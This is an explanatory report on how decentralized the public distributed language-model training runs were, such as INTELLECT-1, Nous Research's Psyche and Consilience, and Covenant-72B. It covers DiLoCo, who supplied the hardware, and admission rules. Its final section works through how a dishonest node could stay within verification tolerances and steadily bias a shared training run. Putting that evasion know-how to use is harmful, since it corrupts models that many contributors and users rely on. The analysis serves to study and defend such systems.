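# How decentralized the public distributed AI training runs really were

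## What "decentralized" can mean for a training run

Decentralized training means training an AI model on machines in different places that exchange their results over the internet. Developers usually train large models at a single site, on thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) joined by cables far faster than any internet line. Since 2022 several groups have trained language models without such a site. They have called their runs decentralized, community-driven or permissionless, and some have presented them as a counterweight to the few companies that can afford the largest data centres.

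A training run can be "decentralized" under one definition and not under another. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the popular picture of thousands of small data centres or private individuals pooling spare computing power for a run that none of them could manage alone. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the field, uses the term broadly enough to include Llama 3, which Meta trained on 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. It classes that run as "organizational" decentralization, as distinct from the "community-driven" kind. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) would call one firm's run across several sites "distributed", and reserves "decentralised" for runs on community-provided machines with no central coordinator. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) treats open participation as the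 most important criterion, and argues that earlier runs fell short of the full promise of decentralization because they admitted only approved participants.

### Training over the internet

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. At each step, the machines read a batch of text, measure how badly the model predicted it, and compute a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Machines that share the work normally exchange gradients after every step.

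Exchanging gradients after every training step is far too slow over the internet for a large model. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in the autumn of 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) compares the 3.2 terabits per second of a good data-centre link with the 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second available between the machines in that run. At 32 bits per parameter, the gradient is 40 gigabytes, which would take almost eleven minutes to send at 500 megabits per second. A training step took about 23 seconds, so an exchange after every step at that speed would have left the GPUs idle more than 95 per cent of the time.

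Low-communication training gets rid of most of this traffic. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both built on a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, worked out at Google DeepMind. A round of it runs as follows. Every node (one participating unit, also called a peer) starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text. It trains that copy alone for a fixed number of steps, H. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its pseudo-gradient, the total change that H steps of solitary training made to the copy. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients, apply the average to the old shared model, and begin the next round from the result. With k nodes, starting parameters θ, and parameters θᵢ at node i after its H steps, the average is

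Δ = (1/k) · Σ (θ − θᵢ)

Subtracting Δ from θ gives the plain mean of all the copies. Douillard and colleagues got better results when they added momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current round.

They set H at 500, so their nodes communicated 500 times less often. Prime Intellect was more cautious and set H at 100, but it also rounded every number in the exchange from 32 bits to 8, which together cut communication 400-fold. Its nodes trained alone for about 38 minutes between exchanges, which took a median of 103 seconds when all the nodes were in the United States and 469 seconds when they spanned three continents. Covenant-72B used a model seven times as large and an H of only 30, so Lidin and colleagues had to shrink the messages. Each node sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, at two bits each, which made an exchange more than 146 times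 smaller. The nodes trained for 20 minutes and exchanged for 70 seconds.

Training this way lowers quality somewhat, though how much is less settled. The DeepMind experiments, on models of at most 400 million parameters, showed no apparent loss. Eight nodes reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for the same computation with an exchange at every step. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, did find a loss at 1.1 billion parameters. Perplexity was 10.52 with an exchange at every step, 10.76 with one every 125 steps, and 11.14 with one every 500, a gap that they attribute partly to their schedule. Epoch AI, working from the scaling experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), estimates that going from one node to eight does as much harm as dividing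 the training computation by 1.5. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the loss to the step in which the nodes combine their updates. The loss grows with the number of nodes, so designers of a run have a reason to prefer a few powerful nodes to many weak ones.

### Six properties

Low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo make it practical to train a model on machines that are far apart. They work the same way whether the machines belong to one company or to fourteen strangers, so we can infer little about who was behind a run from its use of DiLoCo. "Decentralized" may refer to any of six properties, and the distance between machines bears directly on only one of them.

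Location is where the machines are, whether in one building, across a country, or on several continents. It determines which power failures can interrupt a run and which courts have authority over the hardware.

Ownership refers to who owns the hardware, and it is easy to confuse with supply. A supplier makes a node available to a run but may have rented it from a cloud company, so the nodes from ten suppliers could have ten owners or only two.

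Payment need not follow ownership either. Owners may run their machines at their own expense, or a sponsor may rent machines in order to donate them. The operator may also reward suppliers in money or cryptocurrency. (The operator is the organisation that designs a run, chooses its data and settings, and can start or end it.)

Admission concerns who may join a run. A whitelisted or permissioned run is open only to participants the operator has approved. A permissionless run is open to anyone who meets published technical conditions, without individual approval.

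Direction refers to who chooses the model's design, training text and settings, and who decides when the run stops. Letting anyone join a run does not by itself give them a say in these decisions.

Minimum hardware is the smallest machine that can do useful work in a given run. It limits who can take part even when admission is open. If a run requires eight data-centre GPUs, for example, very few households can join.

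Two imagined cases show how widely these senses of "decentralized" can differ. Their numbers, fourteen servers and eight cities, are based on INTELLECT-1, which used up to fourteen servers at once, in up to eight data centres.

Suppose first that one company rents fourteen servers in eight cities and trains a model on them. The run is geographically decentralized, and a power cut in one city would take out only a server or two. The hardware may even have several owners, if the company rents from several cloud providers, but those owners have no part in the training. The company pays for everything, admits no other participants and makes every decision, so it can end the run at any time.

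Suppose fourteen people each own a server, and all the servers are in one building. Each owner pays for their own server and can withdraw it, but can't switch off the others. A fire, a court order or a dispute with the landlord would end the run for all of them. This description leaves two of the six properties open. The owners might accept anyone with a server or only their friends, and they might vote on the training data or let one owner make every decision. Because the servers are in the same building, the owners could also connect them with fast cables and wouldn't need low-communication training.

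Someone who fears local disasters would call the company's run the decentralized one, while someone who fears the decisions of one company would pick the one in the building. Kryś and colleagues draw a similar contrast with a grid that sorts runs by the number of contributing parties and the number of places. They put INTELLECT-1 in the corner for many parties and many places. They put only a question mark in the corner for many parties in one place, because they had no real example. The grid is an improvement on the single word "decentralized", but its two axes cannot show who paid, who was let in or who was in charge. Kryś and colleagues also say that no training protocol, including INTELLECT-1's, had yet become fully decentralized.

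For a demonstration in the *OpenDiLoCo* work, Jaghouar and two colleagues at Prime Intellect trained a model on four rented servers in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, each hosted by a different cloud provider. They called this a "real-world decentralized training setting". The run was decentralized in location, but one company directed it.

### Why the usual unit is a server

Simple arithmetic helps most in explaining minimum hardware. In DiLoCo and its descendants, every node holds the whole model, and training takes far more memory than the parameters alone. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on memory use in training, gives the standard count for the usual recipe, which mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers and adjusts the parameters with an algorithm called Adam. Each parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for its own value, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep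 Learning* (2026) breaks the 12 down into 4 bytes for a more precise master copy of the parameter and 8 for the two running values that Adam keeps for it. Activations, the intermediate results that a GPU keeps while processing a batch, take additional memory.

A model of 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 160 gigabytes of memory, and one of 72 billion needs about 1,152 gigabytes. The B200 server, the newest of the machines below, has a total of 1,440 gigabytes, according to NVIDIA.

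| Machine | GPU memory | Largest model at 16 bytes per parameter, before activations |
|---|---|---|
| One consumer graphics card | 24 GB | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Server with eight H100 GPUs | 640 GB | 40 billion parameters |
| Server with eight B200 GPUs | 1,440 GB | 90 billion parameters |

A home computer with one such card has too little memory to train either model. The smaller model would need seven cards and the larger one forty-eight, not counting activations. The H100 server has ample memory for the 10-billion-parameter model but only a little more than half of what the 72-billion-parameter model needs. The B200 server can hold the larger model with 288 gigabytes left over, or 36 per GPU.

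Two H100s could just hold the 10-billion-parameter model, and three or four would leave space for activations, so Prime Intellect did not need eight for memory alone. The other reason for using eight was speed. When one copy of a model is too big for one GPU, each GPU keeps a slice of it and fetches the other slices as it needs them, at every step. An internet connection is too slow for that traffic. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* therefore advises training each copy, ideally, on machines in one place with fast links between them. An eight-GPU server has such links built in, so in the large runs a "node" was usually a server of this kind, not a home computer.

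DiLoCo adds to the memory a node needs, because the node must keep a copy of the model from the start of the round to compute its pseudo-gradient. Jaghouar and colleagues kept that copy in the server's ordinary memory, which is plentiful, rather than on the GPUs. In Covenant-72B, each node also had to store the values it had not yet sent, and Lidin and colleagues moved these on and off the GPUs between training and exchange.

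*Orion-100B*, a post by the rival operator Macrocosmos, explains that when every peer holds the full model, the memory of the smallest peer the operator will accept limits the model's size. Larger models therefore require peers with more memory, so fewer can join. Operators can avoid this limit by splitting the model between nodes, as the company Pluralis Research has done.

### The runs

INTELLECT-2, one of the best-documented runs, does not fit the outline above. It was a round of reinforcement learning on an existing model. In such a run, many nodes only use the current model to generate attempted solutions to problems. A program scores the attempts, and a separate group of training nodes uses the scores to update the model. The run's report, *INTELLECT-2*, dates from May 2025.

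Covenant-72B is sometimes called the Templar run, after Covenant AI's Templar platform. According to the company's *Checkpoint-One*, it built the platform for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), the source for the Pluralis run of June 2026, is weaker than the sources for the other runs because it is an opinion article that favours such projects.

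| Run | Operator | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | October to November 2024 | 10 billion |
| Nous Research's 2024 run | Nous Research | 2024 | on the order of 10 billion |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | reported May 2025 | 32 billion |
| Consilience 40B | Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion |
| Pluralis volunteer run | Pluralis Research | by December 2025 | 7.5 billion |
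| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | under way December 2025, reported March 2026 | 72 billion |
| Pluralis run on mixed GPUs | Pluralis Research | June 2026 | 8 billion |

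## Independent supply: who provided the machines for INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect published a list of INTELLECT-1's suppliers, and one of them, the company Arcee AI, stated how much computing time it gave. We can use both to check how independent the supply was.

A run has independent supply when several parties provide its nodes, each decides for itself whether to stay, and none provides so much that the run would fail without it. A supplier who only rents a server can still be independent, because they can stop paying whenever they like. But independent suppliers may still depend on the same host, or on the operator if it rents them the machines. Counting suppliers doesn't show this dependence, and it treats someone who paid for a day the same as someone who stayed for six weeks.

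### Thirty providers and fourteen nodes

Jaghouar and colleagues call the suppliers "independent compute providers" in one place and "independent compute sponsors" in another. They count 30 of them, and give these figures for the run:

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Suppliers over the whole run | 30 |
| Nodes at the start | 4 |
| Most nodes at once | 14 |
| Most GPUs at once | 112 H100s |
| Data centres | up to 8 |
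| Countries | 5 |
| Continents | 3 |
| Duration | 42 days, from 10 October to 22 November 2024 |

The 30 suppliers are the total for the six weeks. If each node had a single supplier, at most 14 took part at the same time, and at most four at the start. In that case, at least 26 joined later, an average of about one every day and a half.

When a new node joined, the others stopped training for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the current model from one of them. With ten nodes at work, each arrival lost the run five to ten server-hours, so a supplier who stayed for only an afternoon might have used up more computing time than they contributed. Prime Intellect had also tried letting the other nodes keep training during the copying. Training stayed stable, but the new nodes' error rose briefly in their first steps, and the company chose the pause because it added nodes only "every few days".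 The pause suited a modest number of suppliers who stayed for days or weeks, but it would not have suited hundreds of people who came and went by the hour.

Prime Intellect did not know how much computing power contributors would provide, so it chose a training schedule that let it decide late how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to train on. Nodes left or failed during the run, and training usually continued without them. The flexible schedule is good evidence of independent supply, since an operator that had rented all the machines itself would have had less need for one.

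### The names

In the acknowledgements, Jaghouar and colleagues thank the companies and individuals who provided computing power, and they name 26. Five are recognisable organisations:

- Arcee AI, which develops small language models
- Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models
- Hyperbolic, which rents out GPUs
- SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry
- Autonolas, or Olas, a cryptocurrency project for AI agents

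Nearly all the other 21 are online handles, such as "toptickcrypto" and "washout_segment_0b", and several refer to cryptocurrency. One entry, "realtek", matches the name of a chip company, but nothing else connects the two.

We can't tell from a handle who a supplier was. Two handles may belong to the same person, and some may belong to employees of the operator. Jaghouar and colleagues do not explain how they established that the 30 suppliers were independent of one another, or why they name four fewer than they count.

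On the model's public description page, *INTELLECT-1* (2024), Prime Intellect again counts 30 "independent community contributors", but it lists 28 names and puts itself first. Most of the other names match the acknowledgements, though some are spelled differently. Besides Prime Intellect, the only clear addition is "Johannes", which is also the first name of Johannes Hagemann, an author of the technical report who works at Prime Intellect. On Prime Intellect's page for another version of the model, *INTELLECT 1 fp32*, the list begins with "samsja", the account that maintains the model's files in Prime Intellect's repository.

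Prime Intellect, the operator, was therefore one of its own suppliers, and two of its staff probably were too. If the count of 30 includes all three, at most 27 suppliers came from outside, which is close to the 26 in the acknowledgements. It was not improper for Prime Intellect to contribute, and somebody had to provide the first four nodes. But its machines were not independent supply, so 26 or 27 is a better count of outside suppliers than 30.

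In *INTELLECT–1*, the post that launched the run, Prime Intellect thanked its partners Hugging Face, SemiAnalysis, Arcee, Hyperbolic, Olas, Akash and Schelling AI, along with "many others". The first five are also the only five recognisable organisations in the acknowledgements. Akash, a marketplace for cloud computing, and Schelling AI appear on neither the 26-name list nor the 28-name one, at least under those names. The public invitation therefore seems to have attracted individuals, or at least people who used handles, and no well-known organisation beyond these partners, which fits the description "community-driven" fairly well.

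Some of the organisations were also collaborators with a stake in the result. Three of the technical report's twelve authors worked at Arcee AI, which helped to refine the model after the main training. Another author, Elie Bakouch of Hugging Face, helped to compose the training data. Neither company belonged to Prime Intellect, and either could have withdrawn its machines. Fortune (2024) identifies five participants in an early Prime Intellect funding round, including the funds Distributed Global and CoinFund, and none of them appears under its own name on the 26-name or the 28-name list.

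### Renting a server in order to give it away

In November 2024, Prime Intellect's instructions for contributors to INTELLECT-1 described only one way to join, under the heading "Rent & Contribute Compute". Contributors went to the company's own platform, selected a ready-made software package for the run, and deployed a server with eight H100 GPUs, the only kind the run accepted. The server joined the run once the software had installed itself. A second section, for people who wanted to contribute their own machines, contained only the words "Coming soon" and an invitation to sign up for news.

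The platform was a marketplace for renting GPUs that Prime Intellect had introduced in July 2024. In the launch post, the company said that anyone could contribute through it and that contributing one's own hardware would become easier later. The work to make this easier was unfinished when training ended. The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*, a news report from that week, describes the company as building a system to let anyone contribute computing power.

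Many of the individuals on the list probably gave money, by renting machines, rather than supplying their own. This is an inference, since Prime Intellect has not said which suppliers rented. But renting was the only way to join that its instructions offered, and few individuals own a server with eight H100s, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Prime Intellect had also planned for people to give money from the beginning, saying in its founding announcement of April 2024 that anyone would be able to contribute "compute, capital and code".

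The inference is weaker for the organisations. Hyperbolic dealt in GPUs and may well have connected servers from its own stock. The launch post promised that people would be able to contribute their own hardware "more easily", which suggests that some could already do so, with more difficulty, by arrangement with the company.

When a contributor used the platform, three different parties provided the node. The contributor paid for it, a cloud company housed the server and probably owned it, and the operator of the run arranged the rental. The run used servers in commercial data centres that were already for rent and split the cost among many people. It did not use spare hardware in homes and offices, as people often imagine decentralized training does.

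Prices were low enough that someone who could never have bought an eight-GPU server could have rented one and contributed it for a weekend. At one time Prime Intellect's home page advertised an H100 at $1.49 an hour. Contributors may have paid a different rate, but at that price a server with eight H100s would have cost about $12 an hour, $286 a day, or $12,000 for the whole run.

Contributors do not seem to have been paid. Jaghouar and colleagues thank them for their generosity, and Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release* lists "new economic incentives" among the company's next steps. The founding announcement had promised contributors part ownership of the models. But Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1 under a licence that lets anyone use it free of charge, so contributors gained no rights to it beyond those everyone has.

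### How evenly the suppliers shared the work

Thirty suppliers who give equal amounts are much less concentrated than thirty of whom one gives almost everything. A common way to express the difference is the effective number of suppliers. If supplier i provides a share sᵢ of the total, the effective number is

N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of suppliers. Thirty equal suppliers have an effective number of 30. If one of the 30 provides half of the total and the other 29 split the rest equally, the effective number drops to just under 4.

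Jaghouar and colleagues published no breakdown by supplier, although the dashboard had a leaderboard of participants during the run. One supplier's share can still be estimated. Atkins, Goddard and colleagues (2024) state in *Arcee AI's Role in the INTELLECT-1 Open Source Revolution* that their company contributed 8,200 hours of H100 time. That is equivalent to one eight-GPU server running for 1,025 hours, or 42.7 days, which covers the entire run.

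The total number of H100-hours is harder to determine. By a standard rule, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, or 6 × 10²² FLOP for 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion FLOP a second at its rated peak, and INTELLECT-1 used between 36 and 41 per cent of that capacity, depending on how far apart the nodes were. At 38 per cent, the run needed about 44,000 H100-hours, of which Arcee AI supplied a little over 18 per cent.

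The effective number is largest if the other 29 suppliers gave equal amounts. On that generous assumption it is

N = 1 / (0.185² + 29 × (0.815 / 29)²) ≈ 18

The timings that Jaghouar and colleagues report can be used to check the estimate of 44,000 H100-hours. At each step a node processed 128 passages of 8,192 tokens, or about a million tokens, and 100 steps took 38 minutes. At that speed a trillion tokens take about 48,000 H100-hours, or 50,000 to 58,000 once the exchanges between nodes are included. These figures are higher than the estimate, probably because the published utilisation figures count some operations that the rule of six leaves out.

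This calculation assumes that one node, not the whole run, processed the 128 passages. The number of steps supports this assumption. Training was about 80 per cent complete at step 74,700, which implies about 93,000 steps in total and nearly 11 million tokens per step. About ten nodes would process that many tokens in a step, which fits a run that grew from four nodes to fourteen.

The 93,000 steps and their exchanges would have taken only 26 to 30 days, but the run lasted 42. Pauses for new nodes and restarts after failures account for some of the difference. If the suppliers kept their servers connected through the idle time, the total for ten servers over 42 days is about 81,000 H100-hours, and Arcee AI's share falls to 10 per cent.

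| Basis for the total | H100-hours | Arcee AI's share | Highest possible effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at 38 per cent utilisation | 44,000 | 18 per cent | 18 |
| Time per step, with exchanges | 50,000–58,000 | 14–16 per cent | 20–22 |
| Ten servers for all 42 days | 81,000 | 10 per cent | 26 |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison. Arcee AI's 8,200 hours match a server kept for the whole run, including idle time, so the total should include the other servers' idle time too. The estimate assumes that all 8,200 hours went into the main training rather than the later refinement, which is the natural reading of what Atkins and colleagues wrote.

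These effective numbers are upper limits, and the true figure was almost certainly lower, because 29 suppliers who joined at different times are unlikely to have contributed equally. If Prime Intellect and the other four recognisable organisations had each also kept one server running throughout, they and Arcee AI would together have supplied about 60 per cent of the total. Even if the remaining 24 suppliers had split the rest equally, the effective number would then have been about 15.

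Whichever total is right, there is no sign in the published figures that one supplier dominated INTELLECT-1. The other 29 contributed an average of between six and thirteen days of one server each, worth roughly $1,800 to $3,700 at the advertised price. These are substantial gifts from individuals, and there were enough of them that the run was more than a project of six organisations.

The supply was fairly well spread over the six weeks, but it was narrower at any given moment, since an average of ten nodes means at most about ten active suppliers. If one had left, the run would have slowed by about a tenth, and training could have continued because DiLoCo averages the updates of the remaining nodes.

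Losing several nodes at once was more serious. Once, four of twelve nodes dropped out together, and Prime Intellect had to go back to a saved copy of the model. Jaghouar and colleagues do not give the cause, but the four nodes probably had something in common, such as a data centre, a software fault or the private network that connected all the machines. If each of twelve nodes independently had a 1 per cent chance of failing in any round of 100 steps, the chance of four or more failing in the same round at any time during the run would be less than half of one per cent.

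Some of INTELLECT-1's suppliers may have shared a data centre, because the run's fourteen nodes were in no more than eight data centres, so at least one must have held two or more nodes. Suppliers who didn't know each other could easily have rented from the same cloud company, and a failure there would have removed all their machines from the run at once. The people who paid for the machines were therefore more independent of each other than the companies that housed them.

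### A step towards a wider pool

Prime Intellect can fairly answer that a run can be new without bringing in new hardware owners. In its earlier *OpenDiLoCo* demonstration, the company's own researchers trained a much smaller model on four rented servers. For INTELLECT-1, it persuaded more than two dozen outside parties to supply servers for a single model, and built software that could handle servers joining and leaving. Jaghouar and colleagues conclude that large-scale training is "no longer confined to large corporations".

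Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also thought the run was important because it showed that people and organisations in different countries could pool their computing power to train one model, ten times larger than earlier models trained this way. He added in his newsletter, Import AI (2024), that such methods could make it easy for groups to combine their resources and compete with the largest companies.

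INTELLECT-1 shows that many payers can share the cost of a model, but not yet that together they can afford one that none of them could have trained alone. At the advertised price, all its H100-hours would have cost between about $66,000 and $120,000, which a single start-up could have paid. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey that uses INTELLECT-1 as its example of community-driven decentralization, credits the approach with "preventing monopolization", but that is a hope for much larger runs. Atkins and colleagues also go too far when they call INTELLECT-1 the first "fully decentralized" training of a language model, because ordinary contributors had to rent their servers through the operator.

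Accepting suppliers from all over the world also made exchanges between machines slower, which cut the share of time spent training from about 96 per cent within the United States to 83 per cent across three continents. A company that chose its own sites could avoid most of this loss by keeping them close together, but an operator that wants many independent suppliers has less choice over where they are.

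Jaghouar and colleagues argue that the right financial incentives could one day raise more computing power for AI than any centralized facility has. They point to the Bitcoin network, which grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in twelve years. But Bitcoin pays the people who run its machines, and its early participants could use an ordinary computer. INTELLECT-1 relied on donated computing power, and the smallest donation it could accept was the use of a server with eight H100s.

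Prime Intellect presented the run as a beginning. Its plans at launch included a marketplace where anyone could contribute machines, and in 2025 it announced *INTELLECT-2* as the run that would "truly open up participation", including to people with consumer graphics cards. Other operators have since assembled larger pools of contributors. In *Agora* (2026), a run limited to 60 contributors at a time reached that limit within two days, and about 70 different contributors took part on a typical day.

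## Permission to join: the whitelisted Nous Research runs

An operator can train a model on machines with many owners and still choose who those owners are. Nous Research, which began in 2022 as an informal group of open-source developers, announced that it would at first choose who could contribute machines, while describing its training network as open to anyone.

### What each rule of entry demands

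To join a whitelisted run, applicants have to identify themselves and wait for the operator to accept or reject them. The operator has to judge people or companies, but it can then rely on ordinary trust. It knows whom to contact when a machine returns bad results, may have a contract with the owner, and can remove the owner from the whitelist.

A permissionless run has no whitelist. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, which describes a scoring system called Gauntlet, assumes that the operator controls neither who registers nor what hardware they use. Anyone with a machine that meets the published conditions can join. The operator has to write those conditions in advance and have a program reject bad work, because anyone it bans can return under another name.

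Some runs are partly permissioned. In Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, the participant's software submits a token from a Hugging Face account and receives a contributor slot. Pluralis uses the token only to establish identity. Nobody has to assess the applicant, but each contributor has a lasting identity, so the company could refuse specific accounts. Places may also run out, as they did in the 60-place Agora run.

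Galaxy Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency firm, uses "decentralized" only for training on permissionless networks that reward their participants. It calls a run "distributed" if participants needed approval, even when several organisations took part. The distinction is useful but hard to keep to. A few pages later, Galaxy Research describes Nous's largest run as training on a "decentralized training network", although Nous had said it would approve the suppliers.

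### Five cloud companies

In December 2024, Nous trained a language model (the 2024 run in the table above) as a public test of DisTrO, its method for training over the internet. Nous gives the model's size as 15 billion parameters. DisTrO's nodes exchange very small updates after every step, rather than large ones rarely, as in DiLoCo. Each node keeps a running average of its recent gradients, converts it into frequencies (much as JPEG does with a picture), and sends only the strongest components. Nous says this cuts the traffic in each step by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

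The computing power came from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster, according to Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*. VentureBeat names the same five as hardware partners. All of them deal in data-centre computing, and none is a private individual. INTELLECT-1's list of suppliers, by contrast, consisted mostly of online handles. Nous also reports that it added more data-centre nodes during the training run, which lasted more than 11,000 steps.

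Five companies are a reasonable spread of suppliers for a test, but Nous did not publish how much machine time each supplied or say whether they donated or sold it. The run was a small consortium if the companies donated the time, but close to the imagined case of one company renting servers in several cities if Nous paid for it. VentureBeat's word "contributions" suggests donations, though reporters also use it loosely for what paid partners provide.

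### Psyche and Consilience

Nous announced Psyche on 27 January 2025, according to OAK Research's *Nous Research and Psyche, the open-source, decentralized AI revolution*. Psyche is a system for running DisTrO training among many parties, with a program on the Solana blockchain that keeps track of each run. It began on a testnet, a trial version of a blockchain network. "To begin with, Testnet compute will be whitelisted," Nous Research wrote. The company would screen suppliers at first and move to a permissionless network "over time". Anyone who wanted to take part was to get in touch by email.

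In the same announcement, Nous said that the network would host consumer graphics cards as well as data-centre ones, and that nodes on the testnet "can participate in any run". The latter is compatible with whitelisting if approved nodes could choose among the runs. Nous also wrote that either "any participant" or "a subset of trusted actors" could train a model on Psyche. Admission therefore seems to be a setting that may differ between runs, so we can't infer from Psyche's design who was admitted to a particular run.

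Nous launched Consilience, its first run on the Psyche network, in May 2025. The company wrote in its launch post, *Democratizing AI*, that Psyche "allows anyone to participate in training large language models". A reader of the opening paragraphs alone would think that the public could already join, but the roadmap a few paragraphs later starts with "a permissioned testnet". LambdaClass, a software company that helped to develop Psyche (and is unrelated to Lambda Labs), went further in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, writing that people with idle machines "such as gaming PCs" could contribute. The Psyche documentation describes a system for "untrusted parties", but it puts the main safeguard in the future tense: Psyche "will ensure" that the model stays coherent.

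The phrase "idle hardware" also suggests home computers more than Nous's own explanation does. In the January announcement, the company said the underused machines were "in data centers globally", where older chips fall idle as the largest cloud companies install new ones. Psyche suits such suppliers well because it divides a run into stretches of, for example, 500 steps, and they can join or leave between stretches. A data centre can therefore lend its machines until a paying customer wants them, which Nous expected to make training cheaper.

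Consilience was to have 40 billion parameters and train on 20 trillion tokens. Nous did not name its suppliers in the launch post or in the later post announcing the run's end. The model was too large for an ordinary home computer to serve as a node, even if Nous had approved its owner. Nous described it as small enough to train on one "H/DGX", meaning one of NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers. Training with Adam requires 16 bytes per parameter, so 40 billion parameters would fill all 640 gigabytes of memory on an H100 server. DisTrO keeps one running average per parameter where Adam keeps two, which should save 4 bytes per parameter and reduce the total to 480 gigabytes, the combined memory of twenty 24-gigabyte graphics cards.

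The plan would have cost far more than a few dozen hobbyists would give, but it was within Nous's means. By the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token, it required 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 80 times as much as INTELLECT-1. At INTELLECT-1's efficiency, that is about 3.5 million H100-hours, or $5.3 million at the $1.49 an hour that Prime Intellect once advertised. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in April that the investment firm Paradigm had led a $50 million funding round in Nous. The company could have rented every machine itself, gone back to its 2024 partners, or admitted others it did not name.

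### The mining pool

The public may also have been able to contribute to Consilience through a "mining pool", which in cryptocurrency is a group whose members combine their machines and share the earnings. Nous does not mention a pool in its announcements of Psyche and Consilience, and it is unclear whether people contributed money, machines or both, or how much. Users were also unsure how the pool worked. In *Mining Pool Contributions*, a May 2025 thread on the company's forum, arcenio (2025) answered another user with "I think so", relying on what a team member had written a few days before.

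Whether people gave money or machines matters a good deal for the rules of entry. An operator can take money from strangers and rent machines it trusts, because money cannot corrupt a model, but work from a stranger's machine has to be checked. If the pool collected money, the public could help pay for Consilience without supplying a node. If it collected machines, Nous would still have had to approve each one under the testnet's rule.

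### Why untrusted work is hard to check

The obvious way to check a node's work is to give the same data to a second node and compare the results. The comparison isn't easy, because two honest nodes don't always return exactly the same numbers.

One cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, does the same again and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 up to 101. A GPU performs billions of such additions and may do them in a different order each time.

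DisTrO adds a second cause. The nodes never average their complete, uncompressed updates, so their copies of the model drift very slightly apart. Each node uses its own copy to choose which components to send. If two components are almost equal in strength, nodes may rank them differently, so that one sends the first and another sends the second. Nous Research thinks these variations hardly affect training, but they make it impractical to compare two results exactly.

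A check therefore has to accept results that are close enough. Nous proposed to combine three measures of closeness, because each of them has a gap:

| Measure | What it counts | What can slip past it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | Items that both results contain, divided by the items in either | The right items in the wrong order |
| Manhattan distance | The sum of the differences in value | Changes that leave the total as it was |
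| Hamming distance | The number of positions at which the results differ | Similar sets with only slight shuffling |

A hypothetical example shows how much freedom such a check leaves an attacker. Suppose each node sends 64 components, and two honest nodes usually agree on 60 of them. Together they send 68 different components, so their Jaccard index is 60/68, or 0.88. Honest nodes sometimes differ more than this, so the operator sets the pass mark at 0.75. An attacker does the work properly, then replaces five components with others it chooses. It still agrees with an honest node on at least 55, so it scores at least 55/73, or about 0.753, and passes.

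The Manhattan distance can be exploited in a similar way. An attacker can copy most of the values more exactly than an honest node would and use the whole permitted difference on the few it wants to change. Nous warned that an attacker might make the differences cancel out, but strictly they cannot, because the measure adds their sizes and ignores their signs.

Small deviations of this kind matter because an attacker can repeat them. If 25 nodes train for 10,000 steps, a check might let each node be wrong by an amount ε at every step. The honest nodes' errors are random, so they partly cancel. Averaged over the 25 nodes, they come to about ε/5 per step and add up to only about 20ε over the run. An attacker who is wrong by ε in the same direction every time shifts the average by just ε/25 per step, but by 400ε over the run, which is twenty times the honest nodes' total. With T steps and k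 nodes, the ratio is √(T/k), so the danger grows with the length of the run. In practice, later training would undo some of the shift. Nous said that only experiments could show how far an attacker can push a run this way.

If the operator narrows the tolerance, it will reject honest nodes. Nous wrote in the Consilience launch post that it had a theoretical model for verification but that "a practical implementation is still an open problem".

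Psyche's other safeguards do not check whether a node's result is correct. Each node publishes a hash of its result, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The hash shows that the node has not altered the result since publishing the hash, but a node can hash a wrong result just as easily, so Galaxy Research is too generous in describing it as proof that the node did the work correctly. Psyche also picks some nodes at random as witnesses, which record whose results have arrived. They submit their records as Bloom filters, compact lists that occasionally show an item as present when it is missing. The filters help establish that a node shared something, but somebody still has to recompute the result to find out whether it was right.

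Spot checks take far less computing than repeating all the work. If other nodes repeat one result in twenty, the run needs 5 per cent more computing, and a node that sends rubbish every time has a 95 per cent chance of being caught within about 60 rounds. But an attacker who stays within the tolerance passes every spot check. Open entry also lets one person register many nodes. If an attacker controls 30 per cent of all nodes and the checkers are drawn at random, its own machines will do about 30 per cent of the checks on its work.

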